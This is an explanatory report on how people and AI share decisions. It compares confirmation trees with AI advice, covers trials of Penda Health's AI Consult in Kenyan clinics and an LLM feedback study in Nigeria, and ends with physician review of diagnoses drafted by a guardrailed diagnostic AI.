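The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person sides with the AI. The formula assumes that both people are equally accurate and that everyone's errors are independent.

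The accuracy of AI advice is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − v) + (1 − h) × a × u.

The second term covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where she is wrong and adopts correct advice. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

**Example: 1,000 moles**

Suppose dermatologists are right in 75% of cases and the AI in 80%, so h = 0.75 and a = 0.80. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 moles, the first dermatologist and the AI will both be right about 600 and both wrong about 50. Only the dermatologist will be right about 150, and only the AI about 200.

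The dermatologist rejects wrong opposing advice 80% of the time (v = 0.20), so she keeps 120 of the 150 correct answers that the advice opposes. She adopts correct opposing advice 34% of the time (u = 0.34), which corrects 68 of the 200 errors it could fix. With advice, she judges 600 + 120 + 68 = 788 moles correctly.

In the tree, a second dermatologist judges the 350 disputed moles. If she is right about 75% of them, as she is about moles in general, the tree gets 862.5 moles right in total. If she is right only as often as the tie-breakers in the ten datasets, it gets 812.5 right.

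| Method | Right when only the first dermatologist was right (150 moles) | Right when only the AI was right (200 moles) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| AI advice | 120 | 68 | 78.8% |
| Tree, independent errors | 112.5 | 150 | 86.25% |
| Tree, observed tie-breaker rates | 70.5 | 142 | 81.25% |

This is an illustration and not an experimental result. It combines invented accuracy rates with averages from ten different tasks.

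### When people and AI make the same mistakes

In the example, the tree gives 50 fewer correct answers when the observed rates replace the independent tie-breaker. Of these, 42 are lost on moles that the first dermatologist got right and the AI got wrong. The second dermatologist is supposed to side with the first in these cases, but the observed tie-breakers did so only 47% of the time.

This is probably because some cases, such as a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole, mislead both people and AI. Keeping their judgments separate doesn't remove these shared errors.

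An error does more damage when the first person and the AI both make it. The tree accepts any agreement between them, so if both call a melanoma a nevus, no second dermatologist sees it. This happens to 50 moles in the example. That number is calculated as if their errors were independent, and it would probably be higher in practice.

**Example: more shared errors**

If the first dermatologist and the AI were both wrong about 100 moles instead of 50, with their individual accuracy still at 75% and 80%, they would both be right about 650 moles and disagree about 250. With the observed tie-breaker rates, the tree would get 803.5 moles right, barely more than the 800 the AI gets alone. It would also need fewer tie-breakers, so a clinic that tracked only its workload would think the system had improved.

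A common measure of this overlap is Cohen's kappa, which compares two judges' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. It is 0 when the two rates are equal and 1 when the judges always agree. In this example, the dermatologist and the AI agree on 75% of moles, compared with 65% by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured kappa, or agreement beyond chance, in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. People agreed with the AI more often than chance would predict in all six, but in five they agreed with one another even more. This suggests that an AI can be a more useful second judge than another person, because its answer is less correlated with the first.

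Even so, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. Whether it can beat the AI depends on how often the two people together correct the AI and how often they spoil its answers. The tree corrects an AI mistake only if both people are right, and it spoils a correct AI answer only if both are wrong. With independent errors, it therefore beats the AI alone only if

h² × (1 − a) > (1 − h)² × a.

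If dermatologists are right 75% of the time, the tree helps only when the AI is less than 90% accurate. With the observed tie-breaker rates, that limit falls to about 83%. Like any review step, the tree can therefore become harmful if the AI improves.

The formal model in *The hybrid confirmation tree* may underestimate the effect of shared errors. In that model, the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. The model therefore implies that when the first person is right and the AI is wrong, the second person will be right at least as often as usual. The observed rate in these cases was 47%, which suggests that the second person is right less often than usual. A better model would also allow the AI and the second person to fail on the same hard cases that the first person gets right.

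### Telling correct advice from wrong advice

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain why advice did worse than the tree. The theory describes how people tell a signal from noise, such as a faint tone from static. Here the signal is correct opposing advice and the noise is wrong opposing advice. Adopting correct advice is a hit and adopting wrong advice is a false alarm, so u is the hit rate and v is the false alarm rate.

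These rates can only come from cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when both give the same answer, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

Two measures describe how a person handles disagreements. The first is discrimination, which is how well she separates correct advice from wrong advice:

d′ = z(u) − z(v).

The second is response bias, which is how reluctant she is to take any advice:

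c = −½ × [z(u) + z(v)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means she adopts correct and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means she tends to reject advice, and a negative c means she tends to accept it.

For the average rates of 34% and 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. People were only slightly able to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and they rejected most of both. Berger and colleagues give both as reasons why advice worked poorly. Explanations did not consistently improve either measure, which may be why explained advice also tended to do worse than the tree.

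The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. By the same formulas, their d′ is about 0.48 and their c about −0.31. They were hardly better than people with advice at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often. These figures are rough because they rest on averages over ten different tasks. They suggest the tree did better mainly because it gave the AI's answer more weight.

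If so, some of the benefit may be available without a second person. Suppose the dermatologist keeps her d′ of 0.43 but becomes much more willing to take advice, with a c of about −0.67. She would then adopt 81% of correct opposing advice and 68% of wrong opposing advice, and her accuracy would be about 81.1%, almost the same as the tree's 81.25%. She would also give up many of her own correct answers, so this is a good idea only when the AI is the better judge and its errors are not especially dangerous.

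The extreme case is the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The tree formula predicts about 70% accuracy there. The tree's largest gain over advice therefore came on a task where always following the AI would have been more accurate than either method. For the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, taking more advice would not have helped. To improve, readers would have needed to get much better at recognising when the AI was right.

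In 37 of 41 comparisons, the signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends the same approach for evaluating AI tools more generally, because measures of accuracy and agreement don't show whether a tool has changed how much evidence people require before deciding.

### What the extra person costs

Advice requires one person per case. The tree requires a second whenever the first person and the AI disagree, so the average number of people per case is

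1 + h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a.

In the first example with 1,000 moles, this is 1.35 judgments per mole, or 350 additional judgments in total. With the observed tie-breaker rates, the tree makes 24.5 fewer errors than advice, or about 14 additional judgments for each error it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the error is, since 14 judgments would be little work to prevent a missed melanoma but a lot to prevent a misclassified beer review.

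The comparison on ten datasets didn't use the same amount of labour for advice as for the tree. A second person might also have improved the results with advice, for example by checking the cases in which the first person had rejected the AI's answer. The size of the tree's advantage over advice that uses equal labour is therefore unknown.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested the effect of adding a second person's opinion to AI advice. Crowd workers with AI advice judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and some always saw another worker's opinion as well. Those workers over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more, took longer, and were not significantly more accurate. Results were similar when the researchers told workers that the second opinion came from another AI. When second opinions were optional, workers who requested them sometimes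 over-relied less without under-relying more, but only if those opinions usually agreed with the AI.

In that design, the first person still makes the final decision and can use a colleague's opinion as a reason to keep her own answer. She can't do this in the tree, because the colleague decides.

*The hybrid confirmation tree*, by Berger and colleagues, compared the tree with a majority vote in which two people judge every case and a third breaks ties. In the paper's six datasets, the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate. It would therefore suit organisations that already pay two experts to judge each case, as many breast-screening programmes do.

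An organisation can also reserve its best people for the disputed cases. In six of the ten advice datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without AI, so the researchers could sort them into low, middle and high performers. Compared with receiving advice, low performers gained 17 points from a tree in which a high performer broke ties, and high performers gained 5.6. When a low performer broke ties, all three groups did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with advice.

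The gains from expert tie-breakers may be overestimated. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they used to build the tree, so someone who guessed luckily would count as an expert and also break ties correctly. This is a particular concern in the melanoma data, where each clinician judged only about 14 moles.

An AI usually gives a probability, and the clinic can also choose how high it must be for the AI to answer "melanoma". At the lowest threshold, the AI calls every mole a melanoma, and one dermatologist who agrees is enough to settle the diagnosis. At the highest, it calls every mole a nevus, and both dermatologists must answer "melanoma" to overrule it. A clinic worried about missing cancers can choose a low threshold, but this will cause more false alarms.

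### Recorded answers and live decisions

The tie-breakers in these studies were ordinary participants who judged a case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it. A real tie-breaker would know that every case she receives is disputed. She might take more care, or she might tire after a long series of difficult cases. She might also see the two earlier answers and learn which came from the AI, and her judgment would then lose the independence that the tree relies on.

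Evidence from breast screening suggests that live tie-breakers may reject more of the AI's mistakes than the recombined answers suggest, and also more of its correct warnings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of readers to settle real disagreements, and the pairs overruled the AI on 93 cases of cancer that it had correctly flagged. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than if it came from a person.

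A dermatologist may also put less effort into her first answer if she knows that an AI will check it, as participants in the nephrology trial may have done when they knew they could revise theirs. Recorded answers from people who expected no check can't show this effect. A live trial could measure it by randomly assigning clinicians to the tree or to advice and allowing both groups the same amount of expert time.

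The AI systems in the ten datasets are also old. They include a simple word-based classifier for the hotel reviews and ChatGPT 3.5 for the news headlines. A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes for the tie-breaker to catch, and might make them on different cases.

### Problems with more than two answers

All of these results concern choices between two answers. The endoscopists and their AI could also answer "uncertain", and ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. To fit the data to two options, the researchers counted all such answers as wrong. In a real clinic, an uncertain answer is a reason to look again, but the tree has no rule for it.

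Diagnosis in general is harder to fit into the tree, because a patient may have any of hundreds of conditions. Suppose a physician diagnoses pneumonia and the AI diagnoses a blood clot in the lung. If a second physician then diagnoses heart failure, there is no majority. The tree's third step requires the clinic to take her answer, but the only reason to prefer it to the other two would be that it came last. The clinic would also need a rule for partial agreement, such as when two lists share some possible diagnoses but rank them differently.

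More possible answers would also make it easier to catch cases where the dermatologist and the AI are both wrong. With two labels, they must have given the same wrong answer, so the tree accepts it. If there were ten equally likely wrong answers and the two erred independently, they would choose the same one in a tenth of these cases. Of the 50 cases in the first example where both were wrong, 45 would become disagreements and go to a second person. Agreement would be stronger evidence of a correct answer, but the clinic would need more tie-breakers.

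Berger and colleagues expect similar benefits for multiple-choice and open-ended problems but have not tested them. The closest evidence comes from larger groups. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written patient cases in which groups of several people and several AI models produced the best diagnoses. It also notes that using such groups in practice needs further research.

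A more basic limitation for treatment plans and other complex decisions is that the tree selects one of at most three separate answers. Nobody combines the first physician's choice of drug with the AI's suggested test, or uses the disagreement to find an option that all three missed.

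## AI checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics

A confirmation tree needs a second expert whenever the first person and the AI disagree, and many clinics don't have one. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Clinical officers, who complete three years of training and an internship, provide most primary care in Kenya.

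Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI review tool called AI Consult. It checks what clinical officers enter in the medical record and alerts them to possible errors. No second person takes part, so the officer who made a mistake also has to correct it.

### When the tool runs and what each colour requires

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The record system runs the AI model whenever an officer finishes one of five fields and moves to another. The fields are the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the medications. The model, a version of GPT-4o, receives everything the officer has entered so far, without the patient's name. Its instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of good responses.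 The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green means no concerns. A tick appears and the officer carries on.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision as it is.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the officer added it.

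An alert can also prompt an examination. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His high heart rate triggered a yellow alert to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### Timing, thresholds and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that are false or unimportant. Penda's earlier version of AI Consult avoided unwanted alerts by running only when an officer clicked a button, but officers used it in only about 60% of visits. The version described above, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit, so its designers had to limit interruptions.

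One difficulty was deciding when to run the check. Penda first considered running it when an officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained the next steps to the patient, and found it awkward to take them back. Running the check after she left each field gave her time to change her mind, but it could start too early. When an officer acknowledged a red alert about one field while typing in another, the system treated this as leaving the second field and checked her half-finished text. This could set off a series of inappropriate pop-ups until engineers changed the trigger. They also reduced the average response time to under three seconds, after heavy use had slowed the system.

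Penda adjusted the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, produce a red alert because they affect many later decisions. Penda relaxed the rules for missing details in the patient's history because acting on every such alert would have required officers to write far more than usual. According to OpenAI, early alerts also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

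Penda also had to change the display. Its first design had only red pop-ups, so it didn't flag moderately severe problems. Officers also waited after each entry in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

A higher threshold for red alerts reduces interruptions but lets more real errors pass without a red alert. Even after these adjustments, some officers complained about alerts that didn't fit local practice or didn't reflect something they had already written.

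### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave half the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult between January and April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The main results cover the period from March, after officers had had a month to get used to the tool:

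| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together with the relative reductions, these estimates imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. With the tool, about half of the treatment plans still contained an error by the panel's standards.

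The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was not far above chance (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement makes the estimated error rates uncertain, but it doesn't favour either group.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. Only about 39% of patients responded. Patients' later behaviour is also a doubtful measure of quality. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps simply because they were satisfied to receive it.

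The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. If the averages differed by about as much, officers spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error the tool prevented, though that time may also have prevented other kinds of errors.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Penda employees co-wrote the paper. Random allocation and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but a trial that involved the developers less and used patient outcomes as its main measure would provide stronger evidence.

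### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran such a trial at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and published it in 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, but two authors held stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, excluding those they could not follow up or who had seen more than one officer.

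The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were lower with AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

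This is probably because the researchers randomised officers, and the officers with and without AI weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, the trial included 329 patients whose officers had AI and 24 whose officers didn't. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison partly measures differences between clinics. The adjusted model allows for differences between clinics and between individual officers.

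**Example: two clinics**

Suppose clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most of the officers with AI work there.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The failure rate is lower with AI in each clinic but higher with AI overall, because most of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

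These numbers are hypothetical. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own data or give failure rates for each clinic, so uneven patient numbers are a likely but unconfirmed cause. The model also gives less weight to a few busy officers with unusual results, which could have contributed.

Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison shows a benefit. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, with an interval from roughly 0.81 to 1.43 even before accounting for many patients sharing an officer. The adjusted interval also includes 1, ranging from odds of failure 45% lower with AI to 8% higher. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

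The trial had too few patients to show whether AI Consult has a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but few primary care interventions halve the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. NPR also described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, although the AI group had eight more failures than the comparison group.

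Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, so they may have shared ideas, which may have hidden part of an effect. One officer in the earlier study thought that AI users' better notes had influenced colleagues without the tool.

### Better care or better notes?

As in the 2025 study, physicians in the trial gave the AI group's notes better ratings. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. The University of Birmingham reported the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the physicians judged decisions by reading notes, and AI Consult encourages officers to write fuller notes, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

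By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. A longer note can make the same decision look better. For example, the physicians in that study could mark a diagnosis as too specific for the recorded evidence. An officer might diagnose allergic rhinitis after hearing that the patient sneezes around cats, but leave that detail out of the note. If an alert prompts her to add it, the apparent error disappears without any change in the patient's care.

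The benefit appeared larger when OpenAI's models rated the notes than when physicians did. The AI group had 21.5% fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% fewer by the physicians'. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as officers wrote them. Officers may have learned to write what such models rate highly.

Agweyu and colleagues found that AI made no significant difference to how often officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. An unplanned comparison across all patients found that spending on antibiotics was US$0.15 lower per person with AI, which suggests that some prescriptions changed.

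*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compared care and documentation more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a plan for each, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

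The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after AI feedback, a drop that could be due to chance. Missing medications became slightly less common, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

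Academic physicians also read the notes of 59 patients they had not seen. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and reported that this share fell by 16 percentage points with AI. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a fall of 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

| Who judged the 59 patients' plans | Change in plans with an error |
|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | −15.8 points |
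| Physicians who had examined the patients | −3.6 points |

This suggests that ratings based on notes can exaggerate the benefit to patients. Another possible explanation is that the academic physicians, who had more training, better understood the long-term risks of uncontrolled high blood pressure. Much of the difference concerned patients with this condition, for whom the AI recommended more care. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the original plan seemed harmful or the rating had changed sharply, so these patients don't represent the whole sample.

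The Nigerian tool and health workers also differed from Penda's, so the study can't show how much of the improvement in Kenya was only in the written records. Njeri's patient shows that an alert can change care. To measure how often this happens, a second clinician would need to examine a random sample of Penda's patients, including some whose officers had no alerts.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

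An alert helps a patient only if the officer sees it, understands it and makes the right change before the patient leaves. In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts in detail, which makes it possible to compare the quality of the alerts with what officers did in response.

| Question | Answers for 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, clearly so 11 |
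| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the officer's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The reviewers considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of it. Even if all the advice they fully followed was sound, they did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 sound recommendations. Partial correction was a larger problem than outright refusal. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following some or all of it.

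The 92% figure covers only the alerts that appeared, so it does not measure sensitivity, the share of errors that AI Consult catches. Advice can also be correct without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

**Example: from 100 errors to corrected errors**

Suppose officers make 100 errors and the AI raises a red alert for 60 of them. If officers correct an error only when they fully follow the advice, they would correct about 12 at the rate in the trial. If following part of the advice is also enough, they would correct about 46. The AI's sensitivity is 60% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the officers' response.

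In the break-even rule, sensitivity sets the maximum share of errors that AI review can correct, and the officers' response determines how close they come to that maximum.

In the 2025 study, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response about any field was still red. During the first month, this rate was 35% to 40% whether or not officers could see the alerts. Penda then appointed officers at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed each officer how her rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed near 40% among those who couldn't.

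Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. They were 4.3% lower with AI Consult during the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. Penda was also fixing delays and rewriting the instructions during that month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The share of visits with a red first response also fell in the AI group, possibly because officers were learning.

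The "left in red" rate has a weakness as a target because it doesn't distinguish between officers who turn an alert green by changing the treatment and those who do it by adding words to the note. The later trial introduced no new incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason officers left so much of it undone.

Some delays were outside the officers' control. Officers who wrote their notes after seeing a patient might receive an alert about a medication the pharmacy had already handed over. Penda coached them to write during the visit instead.

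Officers also need to recognise bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, before Penda introduced the automatic version. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, officers fully removed a risk that was in the first version of their notes.

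More risks disappeared than appeared, but the counts don't show whether they were equally serious. Officers in that study didn't use some of the good advice and accepted more than half of the harmful advice. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. So a person who makes the final decision won't reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

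### What a check of the record can miss

AI Consult checks only what an officer has entered. If she doesn't ask about chest pain, or doesn't write down the answer, the AI may have no sign that anything is wrong. It can flag an obviously empty field, but it can't determine what the patient would have said.

Korom and colleagues examined 12 reports of possible harm to patients. In three of them, the AI could not have helped because the officer never entered the necessary detail or the patient left too early. In another three, the record contained a problem that the AI failed to handle, such as a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In the other six, including two in which the patient died, the AI had raised alerts that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the officers had no access to them, didn't see them or didn't act on them.

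The colours themselves also show that the AI misses errors. Korom and colleagues compared the AI's final response about each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Green diagnoses and treatments were less likely to contain an error, but the physicians judged that a fifth of green diagnoses and a third of green treatments did. The colour had no clear relationship with the error rate in the choice of tests.

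The physicians used the same notes as the AI, so missing information can't explain these failures. Either the AI didn't recognise the errors or the physicians applied a different standard. The table leaves out errors that can't be detected from the notes, so the true number of errors in green visits may be higher.

The AI also reads the officer's diagnosis before judging it, so some green responses may be due to anchoring on the officer's mistake. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o became less accurate when it read misleading notes from physicians.

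In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information mattered by giving the AI the symptoms that the physician had recorded. The AI's feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Better records would help, but an AI also has to interpret them correctly.

### Adding ordinary human review

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) illustrates the same problem outside medicine. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food, but the state agencies that calculate each household's benefit sometimes pay too much or too little. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of total benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. The paper simulates how extra checks before payment could help states stay below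 that limit.

The AI in the simulation looks for inconsistencies in a household's file and flags them for a reviewer. For example, it might detect that a caseworker has copied the wrong wage from a payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumes the AI can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file would contain no sign of it.

He compared three designs:

- With AI flags alone, reviewers check only the specific problems that the AI has flagged.
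- With risk-based review, a statistical model ranks households by their likelihood of error, and reviewers search the highest-risk files without AI flags.
- With combined review, reviewers check all the AI flags and then search unflagged files, starting with those at highest risk.

In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) began at or above the 6% limit. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk-based review brought 25, and combined review brought 26. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

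The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they correct 64% of detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8). Even if the AI flagged every error it can detect, flags alone would bring only 21 jurisdictions below the limit, because unreported income and similar errors would remain. If the AI could also detect those errors, flags alone would be enough in all 27 jurisdictions. If it could detect only mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, flags alone would be enough in 14.

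No state tested these designs, and all the detection and correction rates are assumptions. The simulation also assumes that an ordinary review has a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part of the file being checked, including errors that leave no trace. A reviewer who reads only the same papers as the AI could not detect undisclosed income. She would have to call the applicant or obtain other records, which might take longer than the ten minutes allowed for each part. The greater reach of human review in the simulation therefore comes partly from this assumption.

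Combined review failed only in the District of Columbia, which needed to remove about 57% of its error costs but removed 55%, partly because reviewers who checked a flag didn't search the rest of that file. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search the unflagged parts too, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, but most needed to spend more on review.

A clinic could make a similar change by having a second clinician examine some patients whose records are green, and by asking officers who receive an alert to reconsider the whole case. Both steps would take time, which the clinics have little of, and neither Kenyan study tested them.

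## Physicians review diagnoses and plans drafted by AI

In the Kenyan clinics, an officer decides first and an AI looks for errors. In human review, the AI first drafts the diagnosis and plan, and a physician then checks them. Starting from a draft may save the physician time, but she can also anchor on it.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews patients by text. Because diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities for licensed professionals, the researchers built a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, which takes the patient's history but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician.

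### How guardrailed AMIE divides the work

1. The AI asks the patient about symptoms and medical history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, asks more questions to narrow the list, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second AI agent checks every reply and rewrites any that contain individual advice, such as "this is probably a kidney infection".
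2. The AI drafts a message to the patient and a note in four parts: what the patient reported, objective findings, likely diagnoses and a plan.
3. A physician reads the draft next to the full transcript. She can edit any part of the draft, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do the third step at any time, so she doesn't have to be available during the interview.

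Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The 20 clinicians in each human group followed the same restriction on advice as the AI and wrote the same kind of note and message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed and edited the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. Independent physicians rated the drafts before and after the edits.

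The unedited drafts show how well the AI did alone. The study has no equivalent baseline for physicians because no group of them saw the patients in the ordinary way.

### What the reviewers approved and changed

| Measure | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
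| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Diagnoses improved by the reviewer's edits | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The AI's cases had the best overall quality, mainly because its drafts were better to begin with. The reviewers' edits improved its diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved diagnoses more often in the drafts written by people.

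The break-even rule predicts this when the first draft is better. Vedadi and colleagues also point to regression towards the mean. Ratings vary partly by chance, so a draft with an unusually high first rating will tend to score lower the second time, even if the edits did no harm.

Across all groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections, but the independent physicians found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. The two may have disagreed partly about what makes a good note. Reviewers often shortened the AI's long notes by deleting its reasons for the list of diagnoses, and an independent physician who valued those reasons would rate the shorter note lower. The independent physicians may also have imagined a different clinic, with different tests available.

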